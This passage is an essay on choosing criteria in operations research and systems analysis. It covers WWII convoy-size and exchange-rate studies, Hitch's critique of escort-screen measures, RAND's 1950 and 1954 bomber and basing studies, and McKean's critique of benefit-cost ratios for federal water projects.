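| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The convoys lost about one ship each regardless of size, so a ship in the largest group faced about a third of the danger it would have faced in the smallest. The authors admitted that there had been too few losses, fortunately, for unquestionable statistics, but they also had physical reasons to expect the result. They estimated that the distance at which a U-boat detects a convoy of n ships grows roughly as n<sup>1/3</sup>. Grouping the ships also divides the number of separate targets by n. The expected number of contacts therefore changes by a factor of

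n<sup>1/3</sup> ÷ n = n<sup>−2/3</sup>,

which for 64 ships is one-sixteenth. Once a U-boat reaches a firing position, a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can cross only three or four columns of ships. Adding more columns to the convoy does not give the torpedo more ships to hit.

Morse and Kimball also judged these battles by an exchange rate, the number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship sunk. Let n now be the number of U-boats in the attacking pack and c the number of escorts. Over the middle range of the data, the number of merchant ships lost per attack was roughly proportional to n/c, and the number of U-boats lost to n × c. The exchange rate is then proportional to

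(n × c) ÷ (n/c) = c<sup>2</sup>.

Doubling the escorts quadruples the exchange rate, because the escorts both save merchant ships and sink U-boats. The formula does not include the number of merchant ships, but merging two convoys into one gives the new convoy both sets of escorts. Morse and Kimball concluded that the case for large convoys was persuasive "from any point of view".

The square law is only a rough fit, and Morse and Kimball noted that their figures for losses at different escort strengths fluctuated widely. In Sternhell and Thorndike's figures for the same two years, each U-boat in a pack sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had about three escorts, 0.75 when it had about seven, and 0.34 when it had about eleven. More escorts clearly helped, but if losses were inversely proportional to the number of escorts, going from three to seven should have cut losses by about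 half.

The analysts gave their findings to the authorities who controlled the convoys, who could test the prediction with trials and who increased the average convoy size. According to Morse and Kimball, the gain was much greater than predicted, because attacking North Atlantic convoys was no longer worthwhile and the U-boats went elsewhere. Convoy size was only one cause of the victory. Most histories, as Watts describes them, credit it to Allied advances in anti-submarine warfare generally and to code-breaking.

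### What the exchange rate leaves out

The U-boats' departure shows a flaw in the exchange rate. The best result for the Allies would be for U-boats never to attack, but then no U-boats or merchant ships would be sunk, and the exchange rate would be zero divided by zero.

McKean referred his audience to Hitch's 1953 article for a discussion of the shortcomings of ratios. The most important objection for convoys is in Hitch's comment on Koopman, where he insisted that a low-level criterion be consistent with the aims above it. He wrote that the basic reason for having anti-submarine formations was to enhance the flow of war shipping. The exchange rate counts only sinkings, so a convoy system could have an excellent exchange rate and still deliver too little cargo.

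Loss totals for the whole campaign have the same gap. In November 1942, the worst month, U-boats sank nearly 730,000 tons of shipping in all theatres, and Germany lost only 13 of them. Watts argues that such totals give little insight into why the Allies won, and that the evidence does not support the conclusion many people drew, then and later, that Germany came close to cutting Britain's supply line.

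In *ASW Part II*, the Navy's analysts called anti-submarine warfare "not an end in itself" but a means of keeping the ocean usable for transport. Sternhell and Thorndike also worked out how much convoys reduced the cargo delivered. A ship that is ready to sail has to wait for the next convoy, and larger convoys leave less often. When a large convoy arrives, its ships may also have to wait for a berth.

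In Sternhell and Thorndike's example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port on each voyage if convoys have 30 ships, but 20 days in port if they have 90. The larger convoys therefore lengthen a voyage from 25 days to 30. Sternhell and Thorndike put the loss of cargo at 20 per cent and compared it to sinking a fifth of the ships at once. (Making voyages 20 per cent longer actually reduces the cargo by a sixth, or about 17 per cent.) They said nobody should accept such a loss unless the larger convoys saved a comparable number of ships.

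Another of their estimates makes it possible to see when that would be true. If ten merchant ships and one escort became ready to sail each day, they calculated, a ship in a 90-ship convoy would face only about a tenth of the risk that it faced in a 30-ship convoy, partly because the larger convoy would have more escorts and air cover. Suppose that 30-ship convoys lose a share p of their ships on each voyage and 90-ship convoys lose p/10. In 300 days a ship that survives can make 12 voyages in the smaller convoys or 10 in the larger ones. The expected number of cargoes it delivers is

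- in 30-ship convoys, (1 − p) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 − p)<sup>12</sup>;
- in 90-ship convoys, (1 − p/10) + (1 − p/10)<sup>2</sup> + … + (1 − p/10)<sup>10</sup>.

With no losses, the smaller convoys deliver 12 cargoes and the larger ones 10. The totals are equal when p is about 3.1 per cent, and above that the larger convoys deliver more. Over 150 days the break-even point is higher, about 5.7 per cent, because a ship saved has less time left to carry cargo.

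Actual losses fell on both sides of the 300-day figure. From August 1942 to January 1943, the fast eastbound convoys in the North Atlantic lost 1.3 per cent of their ships per crossing, while the other three series lost between 3.2 and 4.6 per cent. On these rough numbers, a criterion of delivered cargo would favour smaller convoys for the fast eastbound ships and larger ones for the rest, whereas the exchange rate would favour larger convoys for all four series. The calculation leaves out the lives of the crews and the cargo that surviving ships carry after the 300 days, which are both reasons to prefer larger convoys.

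Sternhell and Thorndike used the cargo criterion to judge whether ships should sail in convoy. In June 1943, ships in US coastal convoys spent 43 per cent of their time in port, nearly half of it waiting for a convoy to form. They carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried by sailing alone. But Sternhell and Thorndike assumed that U-boats would sink 20 per cent of independent ships per month at sea, compared with 4 per cent of ships in convoy. After about three months, U-boats would have sunk so many independent ships that the convoyed ships would carry more each month. After six or seven months, the convoyed ships would also have carried more in total.

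The better policy therefore depended on how long the war would last, which an exchange rate does not reflect. Sternhell and Thorndike leaned towards convoys when in doubt, because going without them in a long war seemed a worse mistake than using them in a short one.

Hitch's objection is a sound criticism of the exchange rate, but less so of the analysts who used it. Morse and Kimball wrote that recommending larger convoys required some knowledge of how ships behave in port, to be sure the change would not have harmful side effects. They had considered the reduction in cargo delivered but left it out of the number they used to compare convoys.

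### Hitch's escort screen

Koopman had suggested judging an escort formation's defensive value by the probability that it keeps submarines from penetrating the screen, the ring of warships around a convoy. Hitch accepted that this might be a good criterion for some tightly constrained, low-level problems. For example, an escort commander with six warships, 40 merchant ships and a fixed sailing date can sensibly arrange the warships to let as few submarines through as possible. But Hitch thought the criterion had "the familiar marks of casual selection", since a navy could get the best score by keeping its ships in harbour.

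An analyst can rule that answer out with a side constraint that the ships must sail. The best answer then is to make the screens extremely dense.

A hypothetical example shows why this is also a bad answer. Suppose that a navy has 96 escorts and sails its merchant ships in convoys of 40. Sternhell and Thorndike drew a straight line through their data on escorts. On that line, each additional escort stops about 6 per cent of the attacking U-boats, so 16 escorts stop them all, though they doubted that the line held that far. With six escorts per convoy, the navy can protect 16 convoys at a time, or 640 merchant ships, but more than 60 per cent of the U-boats get through. With 16 escorts per convoy, no U-boats get through, but the navy can protect only six convoys. The criterion favours 16 escorts per convoy, although this leaves 400 of the 640 merchant ships waiting in port.

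Hitch asked whether enough shipping could cross the Atlantic with so few screens. He supposed that someone could constrain this solution too, and ended the example there. The natural constraint is a minimum amount of shipping, say 480 merchant ships at sea at any time. With convoys of 40 ships, the navy would then sail 12 convoys with eight escorts each. It would never send a 481st ship, however badly the army needed the cargo, because protecting it would take escorts away from the others. The analyst would also have to limit the size of a convoy, because otherwise the navy could put all 480 ships into a single convoy with all 96 escorts, which no port could handle.

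Hitch warned his colleagues to beware of criteria that need repeated constraints to prevent absurd results. Each new constraint is evidence that the criterion omits something people care about, and the constraint only sets a limit on that thing. In the example, requiring 480 ships results in eight escorts per convoy, while requiring 640 would result in six. The important decision was therefore the choice of that number, which had to be made without guidance from the criterion.

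The right minimum would lead to the right answer, but to find it an analyst would have to know how much extra risk to the ships is worth accepting for more cargo, and if he knew that, he could put it in the criterion. He is also unlikely to add a constraint until an answer looks absurd. Everyone can see that a navy should not stay in harbour, but a screen of ten escorts looks reasonable even if eight would be better.

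Hitch objected to constraints added only to correct a criterion, such as those on the escort screen. His own criterion for bombers, the most target destruction for a given budget, also contains a constraint, but a budget limits what the Air Force can buy whatever criterion it uses.

He also discussed how to judge a formation that has to both protect ships and sink submarines. He thought it wrong to find the best formation for each purpose separately and then combine the two. Analysts should look for a common measure. If they can't find one, they should look for a formation that does nearly as well as any other for both purposes, and they may have to invent it.

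Morse and Kimball describe a wartime comparison that did use a common measure, merchant ships saved. Aircraft could escort convoys, bomb U-boat bases, or patrol the Bay of Biscay, which most Atlantic U-boats crossed on their way to and from port. The analysts counted a U-boat sunk in the Bay as six to eight ships saved, because a U-boat on patrol typically sank about eight ships before the Allies sank it, and the Germans needed about six months to train a replacement crew. The results per hundred flights for the second half of 1942 were as follows.

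| Use of aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys continuously | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

Because U-boats attacked or threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time, Morse and Kimball concluded that a navy with more aircraft than it needed to escort threatened convoys should send some to the Bay. Some bombers could not escort convoys but could attack the bases between other missions. The measure left out delays to cargo, but it put attack and defence on one scale and was much closer to the aim than a count of U-boats sunk.

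### Why bad measures did limited harm

Wartime analysts could often find out within months whether a recommendation had worked. In one region, aircraft found many more submarines inshore than further out, but only because three-quarters of the flying took place close to shore. An analyst divided the contacts by the hours flown and found that an hour of flying in the outer zone produced about ten times as many contacts as an hour in the inner zone. The raw totals might have persuaded planners to fly even more inshore patrols.

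The planners moved some flights farther out. Submarines in the outer zone soon became more cautious and the rate of contacts there fell, but it remained about three times the inshore rate. Morse and Kimball added that contacts were not the only purpose of the patrols and that other considerations favoured flying inshore.

The British could track the contest between their aircraft and U-boats in the Bay of Biscay month by month through the sweep rate, the area an aircraft effectively searched per hour. They estimated it from sightings, flying hours and the number of U-boats in the Bay. In late summer 1942 the rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier value because the Germans had fitted their U-boats with receivers that detected British radar. Early in 1943 the British began fitting radar that the receivers could not detect, and by midsummer the rate had recovered.

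The Germans then sent out far fewer U-boats and ordered those they did send to stay submerged in the Bay as much as possible. The sweep rate fell again, even though the Allies wanted fewer U-boats at sea. The sweep rate alone would have suggested that things were getting worse, but the British were also estimating how many U-boats were in the Bay.

Quick feedback therefore protected the Allies from a poor measure, as long as somebody was also watching the result they cared about. If larger convoys had delayed too much cargo, the exchange rate would not have shown it, but dock officials would have noticed ships queuing outside the ports, and the navy could have sailed smaller convoys within weeks.

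Feedback helped less when people counted the wrong thing or when events were rare. The argument over the merchant ships' guns lasted nearly a year, while reports that could have settled it were coming in. The torpedo nets took longer to judge because their value could be measured only when torpedoes reached them, and the Allies had paid for nearly 600 sets before that had happened often enough.

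## RAND's bomber studies of 1950 and 1954

RAND's analysts were planning for a war that had not happened, so they could not learn from each month's combat losses. In their first large bomber study, they ranked forces by the damage a single atomic strike would do to the Soviet Union, and the Air Force rejected their advice. A second group, studying where to base the bombers, also asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. The Air Force accepted that group's main recommendation.

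### Paxson's single strike

RAND began the first study in 1946. According to Watts, RAND wanted to give the Air Force useful information about the bombers it would soon have, and RAND's mathematicians hoped to put a whole air campaign into equations. In 1947 RAND put Edwin Paxson in charge of the main analysis. He had done operations research for American bombers in England during World War II.

Paxson's team tried to represent every part of an atomic attack on Soviet industry. They estimated the chances that a bomber would have a usable base, get past the defences, identify its target, release a working bomb, and hit the target. They expected to need well over a hundred equations and relationships linking an aircraft's shape, size, weight and engines to its performance to find the best design.

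RAND's analysts could check one of these models against experience. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade used game theory to analyse duels between bombers and interceptors. They calculated that an interceptor in a certain position would destroy the bomber 60 per cent of the time, but in the Second World War, interceptors in roughly that position had succeeded about 2 per cent of the time.

In June 1949 the Air Force asked RAND what diameter a new atomic bomb should have, and RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, used the request to press Paxson for results. Paxson narrowed the problem. He supposed that the Air Force had a fixed amount of fissile material for its bombs and a fixed sum of money to buy and operate a bombing force for four years, and he looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike. His report of March 1950, numbered R-173, still covered some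 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. He ranked them by three ratios:

- damage to Soviet targets, ignoring losses, per dollar of a fixed budget;
- damage per pound of aircraft weight lost;
- damage per crew lost.

All three ratios led him to recommend a turboprop, an aircraft with propellers driven by turbine engines, that could reach its targets without refuelling. The best aircraft by the first two ratios weighed about 107,000 pounds at take-off, and the best by the third weighed about 170,000 pounds. The difference is probably because losing a large aircraft adds no more to a count of crews than losing a small one.

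### Why the Air Force wanted jets

The Air Force had already committed itself to jets in late 1948, when it ordered 87 B-47s, its first all-jet bombers, and chose an all-jet design for the long-range B-52. When General George Kenney had the staff of the Air University, the Air Force's school for officers, examine Paxson's study, they found two faults in its reasoning.

Paxson had assumed that money would be scarce, and the Air University staff argued that jets would be more efficient than turboprops if the budget were larger. His assumption was reasonable at the time, since President Truman had proposed only $14.3 billion for national defence in fiscal year 1950. But North Korea invaded the South three months after Paxson finished, and the Defense Department's budget authority rose to more than $47 billion in fiscal year 1951 and more than $60 billion in 1952.

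The staff also objected that Paxson counted only one strike. Bombers that return can attack again, so a force that survives well has a value that his first ratio left out. Suppose that a budget buys either 100 turboprops, of which 60 per cent reach their targets and return from each strike, or 60 jets, of which 90 per cent do. Each bomber that gets through destroys one target. (All of these figures are invented.)

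| | Turboprops | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed in the first strike | 60 | 54 |
| Targets destroyed in the second strike | 36 | 49 |
| Targets destroyed in the third strike | 22 | 44 |
| **Total** | **118** | **147** |

The turboprops win if the analyst counts only one strike, and the jets win if he counts two or more. Paxson included losses in his other two ratios, but he weighed them against the damage done and did not account for how they would reduce later strikes.

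Watts adds that Paxson considered only an all-out strike on industry. The Air Force might instead have wanted to attack Soviet nuclear forces, or to launch a limited first strike to persuade Moscow to stop an invasion of Europe. Paxson also assumed that the United States would have no hydrogen bombs before 1960, but the country tested its first thermonuclear device in 1952 and had a production bomb in service by 1955.

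Watts thinks the B-52's long career largely vindicates the officers who chose jets. The aircraft entered service in 1955, and the Air Force expects to fly some of them until at least 2040. Nobody in 1950 could have known that, so it is weak evidence that the officers reasoned better than Paxson. But the Air Force has also used the B-52 as a conventional bomber, which shows how much of a bomber's value can lie outside the first day of a nuclear war.

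### Why a ratio can mislead

Watts also criticizes Paxson's use of ratios, and quotes an example that McKean gave in 1964. One bombing system, already on hand, would destroy ten targets for $1 billion, and another would destroy 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys ten targets per billion dollars and the second only four, but McKean thought the first might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

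If the Air Force must destroy 200 targets, only the second system is adequate. If it instead has a fixed budget of $50 billion, the better choice depends on what else the money can buy. If it could buy 50 copies of the cheaper first system, and each copy destroyed another ten targets, they would destroy 500 targets in total, and the ratio would have identified the better choice. McKean's example works only if the first system cannot be expanded this way.

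It might not, because the old bombers may reach only a few targets easily, so that each further target costs more than the last. Suppose that for a budget of B billion dollars the old system destroys 10√B targets. The new system costs $10 billion to develop and then destroys five targets for every further billion, or 5(B − 10) in all. These invented formulas give McKean's figures at $1 billion and $50 billion.

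| Budget | Targets destroyed, old system | Targets destroyed, new system | Old system, targets per $1 billion | New system, targets per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| $16 billion | 40 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| $25 billion | 50 | 75 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| $50 billion | 71 | 200 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

An analyst who looks for the highest ratio anywhere in the table will choose the old system at $1 billion. But the ratio keeps rising as the force shrinks below that size. A $250 million force would destroy five targets, or 20 per billion dollars.

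Setting a fixed budget prevents this. Below about $18.6 billion the old system destroys more targets, and above that the new one does. Setting a fixed objective also works. To destroy 20 targets, the old system costs $4 billion and the new one $14 billion. To destroy 200, the old system would cost $400 billion and the new one $50 billion. Both systems cost $18.6 billion at about 43 targets, so the two methods agree as long as the budget and the objective correspond.

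With either method, the analyst must still choose which budget or objective to hold fixed, and in this example that choice determines which system wins. An analyst who is unsure can repeat the comparison at several levels. If the same system wins at all of them, he does not need to know which level is right.

Paxson's first ratio was less faulty than it looks. He gave every force the same budget, so dividing the damage by the cost could not change the ranking. He was choosing the force that would do the most damage for a given budget, which is the form of criterion Hitch recommended for bombers. The Air University complained that Paxson had set the budget too low, like an analyst comparing the two systems above at $16 billion when the Air Force was about to have $50 billion.

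The ratios of damage to losses had no such protection, because neither quantity was fixed. A force that destroys five undefended targets and loses one aircraft scores better than a force that destroys 100 targets and loses 40. The exchange rate between U-boats and merchant ships has the same weakness. *What Is the Best System?*, a 1951 paper by RAND economists, added that an analyst who gets the most out of one input will usually waste others. For example, a designer could reduce the number of crews lost by spending far more on each aircraft.

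A ratio is harmless in two situations. The first is when all the options have the same gain or all have the same cost, so the ratio ranks them by the one that varies. The second is when the buyer can choose any amount of each option and the gain rises in proportion to the cost. For example, a driver can compare petrol stations by price per litre without first deciding how much to buy, because the cheapest station for ten litres is also the cheapest for 50.

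McKean called the test of maximum gain at minimum cost "overdetermined", and an analyst who uses it still has to choose a budget or an objective. In the example, the minimum cost is zero, and spending nothing destroys no targets. The test works only when one option is at least as good as every other in both gain and cost, and then the analyst hardly needs a criterion. Otherwise, the analyst has to fix either the gain or the cost, or know how much a further target is worth in dollars.

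### RAND gives up very large studies

Before Paxson had finished R-173, Edward Barlow began another enormous RAND study, this one on air defence. He planned to divide it into 54 component analyses, but his team later cut the number to seven. After the team completed the study in 1951, RAND's managers concluded that future research should concentrate on important component problems with large potential benefits, and that nobody should contemplate another study so broad. In 1952 they abandoned the goal of a mathematically rigorous science of warfare.

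RAND analysts Kahn and Mann (1957) wrote in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* that almost any honest, technically competent person could produce worthwhile results in wartime operations research, but that such people often did badly at systems analysis.

Although the Air Force had rejected Paxson's bomber, it quickly adopted his type of analysis, partly because the appearance of scientific rigour helped it compete with the Navy for money.

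### From choosing sites to protecting the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on overseas bases. Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air bases in the coming fiscal year, including $1.5 billion for overseas bases for the Strategic Air Command's bombers. The request seemed to require comparing terrain, climate and building costs. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant to RAND, found it so mechanical that he nearly turned it down. RAND's managers did not want to staff another large study, so he had to persuade colleagues to join him, mainly the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz.

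*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), took as given the bombers that the Air Force planned to have in 1956 and compared ways of basing and operating them. The force would consist mainly of about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but Soviet targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the bases in the United States. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most of the bombers at home in peacetime and move them overseas when war began.

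This was a good plan judged on distance alone. A B-47 force that refuelled in the air to reach targets 3,600 miles away would cost three times as much as one that needed no refuelling. It would cost five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. An analyst looking for the cheapest way to get bombers to their targets would put the bases as close to the Soviet Union as possible.

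But bases close to Soviet targets were also close to Soviet bombers. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and most would have too little warning for their bombers to take off before an attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the aircraft at these bases. They expected most of the entire bomber force to be seriously damaged on the ground under the existing plan.

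Bombers in the United States were in danger too. A surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there, but with adequate warning most could take off in time, and the loss would be less than 20 per cent. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended more radar, faster evacuation, and a lower threshold for sending the bombers into the air, even if that caused false alarms two or three times a year.

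Counting surviving bombers could reverse a decision about how to spend money. The team considered protecting the overseas bases with more radar, interceptors and blast shelters, and with greater distances between parked aircraft. This would raise the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but reduce the cost per bomber surviving for combat by 35 per cent. If c is the original cost of a bomber, s is the share that survived before and t is the share that survives with the new defences, then

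1.30c ÷ t = 0.65c ÷ s,

so t = 2s. The defences would double the share that survived. A planner who wanted the most bombers for his money would refuse to buy them, but one who wanted the most usable bombers would accept.

### The four basing systems

The final comparison covered four systems, each with appropriate defences. The team calculated the cost of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets with each system while Soviet bombers attacked that system's bases. They considered two Soviet attacks, one with 30 atomic bombs and 200 bombers and the other with 120 bombs and 400 bombers.

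| Wartime system | Main weakness | Cost of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Within easy reach of Soviet bombers | Second lowest in the lighter attack, but about equal to air refuelling in the heavier one |
| Intermediate overseas bases, further back | About as vulnerable, and needed much more refuelling | Worst of the four |
| US bases with refuelling only in the air | Spent most of its budget on tankers | Far higher than with ground refuelling |
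| US bases with refuelling on the ground overseas | Bombers were exposed during short stops abroad | Lowest, and little affected by the size of the attack |

In one comparison of the two US-based systems, a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. A refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing based in the United States. Bombers spent only two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory. With many such bases in irregular use, Soviet planners could not expect to find bombers at any particular one.

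Paxson had looked at one side's initial strike. Wohlstetter's group considered how the Soviet Union might respond to each system. If all the bombers flew the short routes from North America, for example, Soviet commanders could concentrate their fighters in the north. Bombers that refuelled at bases around the edge of the Soviet Union could attack from several directions, forcing the fighters to spread out.

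The team also addressed a rival criterion, the number of strikes in a given time. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a force based overseas might make more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force based at home, and that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight. The 1954 report accepted that shorter missions would let each bomber fly more often. But even if an overseas bomber flew twice as many missions as one at home, the ground-refuelled system would destroy targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas system had to spend too much on supplies, defences and bombers that never left the ground.

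In most of their comparisons, Wohlstetter and colleagues fixed the objective and looked for the lowest cost. They reported that fixing the budget instead would greatly increase the differences between the systems, because Soviet defences could stop only a limited number of bombers at once. Suppose the defenders can shoot down 100 bombers in a raid, and the same money buys 150 bombers under one system and 300 under another. The first system gets 50 bombers through and the second gets 200, so twice as many bombers do four times the damage. If the objective is to get 50 bombers through, each system needs 150, and the first costs only twice as much as the second.

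### How much the study changed

According to Watts, the Air Force adopted the main recommendation as policy after a group of its own staff officers reviewed the study. It sharply cut its planned work at overseas bases and saved about $1 billion in construction. Both claims come from a history that Quade, who had advised the study team, wrote for RAND in 1964.

RAND may have caused only part of the change. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force's plans already had many elements of the system they preferred and were moving closer to it. Heavy bombers were already going to be based in the United States and use overseas bases mainly as stops, and recent plans treated some medium bombers similarly. They attributed the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, which Air Force planners could see without RAND's help.

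Some of the changes that the 1954 report describes as under way may have been responses to the study itself, because the team had been briefing the Air Force long before the report appeared. According to RAND, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had the work accelerated in 1952, and analysts completed the first phase in 1953 and presented it widely. Watts counts some 92 briefings. RAND probably sped up and extended a change that the Soviet bomb would eventually have forced on the Air Force.

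### Whether it solved the criterion problem

Watts describes the criterion that emerged from the study as whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. He relies partly on a 2016 telephone conversation with Andrew Marshall, the RAND economist who had commented on a draft of the report more than 60 years earlier. In their final comparison, however, Wohlstetter and colleagues ranked the systems by the cost of destroying a fixed set of targets rather than by bomber survival. Bombers lost on the ground raised that cost.

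The difference matters because the team would have chosen another system if it had considered only survival. It found that a US-based force refuelled only in the air would be less vulnerable at its bases than the system it recommended, but rejected that option because it cost so much that the Air Force could afford far less striking power. An analyst who cared only about survival could also have recommended keeping every bomber in the middle of the United States, out of range of its targets.

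So their criterion had much the same form as Paxson's first one, since both compared target destruction with cost. They improved on his by also counting losses on the ground, the enemy's response and later strikes. McKean had advised analysts to check whether a low-level criterion was consistent with the aims above it, and these additions brought the calculation closer to the Air Force's aim of being able to retaliate.

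Their result was also easier to accept because it did not depend on one exact criterion. In the cases they tried, ground refuelling did best whether they fixed the objective or the budget, and whether the attack was light or heavy. Wohlstetter's group therefore did not have to determine the correct budget or predict the Soviet attack precisely. In R-173, by contrast, a larger budget or a second strike could change the recommendation.

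That range was limited, since most of the campaigns were against a single set of industrial targets. The authors acknowledged that overseas bases had an advantage if the bombers had to slow a Soviet advance, because those targets would change quickly. They also did not measure the probability of deterring a war, which was the general American objective. They could estimate how many factories the surviving bombers would destroy, but not how many it would take to deter Soviet leaders from attacking.

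Overseas bases also served other purposes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter replied to a critic of a later article. He called the bases indispensable and explained that he had dealt at length with only one of their functions, supporting the strategic deterrent force. In Hitch's terms, the bases' political and economic effects were spillovers. Hitch had used the choice between American and overseas bases as his example of a question that an analyst could not separate from larger ones.

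The recommended defences also depended on having time to get the bombers off the ground. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) tentatively found that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might be able to build such missiles by the end of the decade and had already begun looking for other ways to protect the bombers.

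## McKean's study of federal water projects

McKean also studied dams, levees and irrigation works. Many of their gains have a price, unlike an air force's better chance of deterring a war. A farmer can sell the extra crops he grows with water from a reservoir, and an engineer can estimate the cost of repairing a town after a flood. McKean found that federal agencies were using a faulty criterion for these projects too, which suggests that missing prices were not the only source of the criterion problem.

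He presented the full study in *Efficiency in government through systems analysis* (1958). Excerpts from it made up most of an earlier RAND paper, *Criteria for the Selection of Water-Resource Projects* (McKean, 1955). The federal government was then spending $1 billion to $2 billion a year on water projects, and a presidential commission thought the total might reach $70 billion to $100 billion over the next generation.

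### How the agencies justified a dam

The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to take part in a scheme only if the scheme's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded its estimated costs, as the campaign group The Corner House recounts in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The main builders were the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which developed irrigation in the western states. They divided a project's yearly benefits by its yearly costs and called it economically justified if the ratio was above one. Officials generally favoured projects with higher ratios, though McKean acknowledged that politics and other objectives also affected the choice.

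To estimate the benefits of flood control, engineers used a river's past records to work out how often to expect a peak flow of each size. They estimated the damage from each flow, calculated the average damage per year with and without the project, and counted the difference as the benefit. For example, if a river causes $2 million of damage once in 50 years and $200,000 once in five years, each kind of flood costs an average of $40,000 a year, or $80,000 in total. Levees that stop only the smaller floods would reduce the total to $40,000, so their benefit is $40,000 a year.

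A ratio above one means that benefits exceed costs, so the ratio is harmless when officials only have to accept or reject a single project. It can mislead them when they have more good projects than money and must rank them. McKean showed this with two hypothetical projects that each require a $10 million investment and last ten years. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and he left out discounting to simplify the arithmetic.

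| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits | 15 | 5 |
| Yearly operating costs | 4 | 0 |
| Yearly share of the investment | 1 | 1 |
| **Ratio of benefits to costs** | **3 to 1** | **5 to 1** |
| **Net gain over ten years** | **100** | **40** |

The agencies would have preferred B, although A produces two and a half times the net gain from the same investment. McKean compared their mistake to judging a shop by its sales per dollar of expenses. A business with sales of $102 million and expenses of $100 million makes only 2 per cent on its sales, but it may be anything from "a bonanza to a dud", depending on how much its owners invested.

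The ratio also depends on bookkeeping. If an accountant subtracts A's operating costs from its benefits instead of adding them to its costs, A's ratio becomes 11 to 1 and it ranks above B, although its net gain is still $100 million.

McKean's criterion was the largest increase in present value from a given investment budget. Present value is the value today of all future gains minus costs. The criterion assumes that investment money is the scarce resource. If operating costs came out of the same limited fund, the $50 million that A needs could pay for five projects like B, with a net gain of $200 million. The ratio would then identify the better choice if the government could find five such projects, just as it would for bombers that the Air Force could buy in any number.

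### The Santa Maria levees

McKean's real example was the Santa Maria project, about 130 miles northwest of Los Angeles. It combined a reservoir for irrigation and flood control with levees and improvements to the river channel. The official benefit-cost ratio for the whole project was 1.87 to 1.

McKean asked whether the levees and channel work were worth adding to the reservoir. By the official estimates, they would add $446,000 to the yearly cost, and the complete project would prevent $600,000 of flood damage a year. McKean could not find an official estimate for the reservoir alone, so he estimated that it would prevent at least $200,000 a year. The levees and channel work would therefore prevent at most another $400,000 of damage a year, although they would have prevented $500,000 without the reservoir.

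| Levees and channel work | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built without the reservoir | $500,000 | $446,000 | $54,000 |
| Added to the reservoir | $400,000 | $446,000 | −$46,000 |

(The first row assumes that they would cost the same without the reservoir.)

An official who looks only at the ratio for the whole project will build everything. If he examines each part, he will build the reservoir and leave out the levees and channel work. If he decides against the reservoir for some other reason, he should reconsider the levees.

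McKean called his estimates rough. The levees would have paid for themselves if the reservoir alone had prevented less than $154,000 of damage a year. But another official document put the cost of the levees at $476,000, which would make the loss larger. He also considered the agencies' analysis better than many others because they had compared reservoirs of several capacities at different sites, though they had not reported separately on the levees.

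Analysts still have to consider the whole river basin, because the value of each part depends on what else is there. McKean imagined an agency that ranks three projects: planting forests, preventing forest fires and building levees downstream. If the agency ranks forests first and levees second, planting the forests changes the value of the other two projects. The new trees reduce runoff, so the levees prevent less damage, while fire prevention becomes more valuable because there is more forest to protect. Fire prevention may now be the better choice, so the agency should not just take the next project from last year's list.

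Looking at increments also avoids some arbitrary accounting. A single dam can provide flood control, electricity and drinking water, and no calculation can establish how much of its cost belongs to each. In a comment published with a later paper of McKean's, the economist Jesse Burkhead called the usual ways of dividing such joint costs conceptually unsatisfactory. An official can decide whether to add turbines without dividing the cost of the dam, because the decision depends only on what the turbines would add to the project's costs and benefits.

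### Costs elsewhere and benefits counted twice

McKean's rule was that a resource costs whatever people give up by using it, so a project's costs include losses that never appear in the builder's accounts. For example, water that farmers take from a river for irrigation can no longer turn turbines downstream. If irrigation raises the farmers' net income by $300,000 a year, but the same water would have produced electricity worth $120,000, the net benefit is $180,000, whoever owns the power station. At Santa Maria, a steady trickle from the reservoir would replace the occasional floods that scoured the channel clean, so keeping the channel clear would cost more.

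An analyst can also count the same benefit twice, as the Santa Maria figures show. The levees alone would prevent $500,000 of damage a year and the reservoir alone about $200,000, but together they would prevent $600,000, not $700,000, because both would stop some of the same damage. An irrigation analyst makes a similar mistake by counting both the farmers' higher future income and the higher price of their land, since that income is why buyers pay more for the land.

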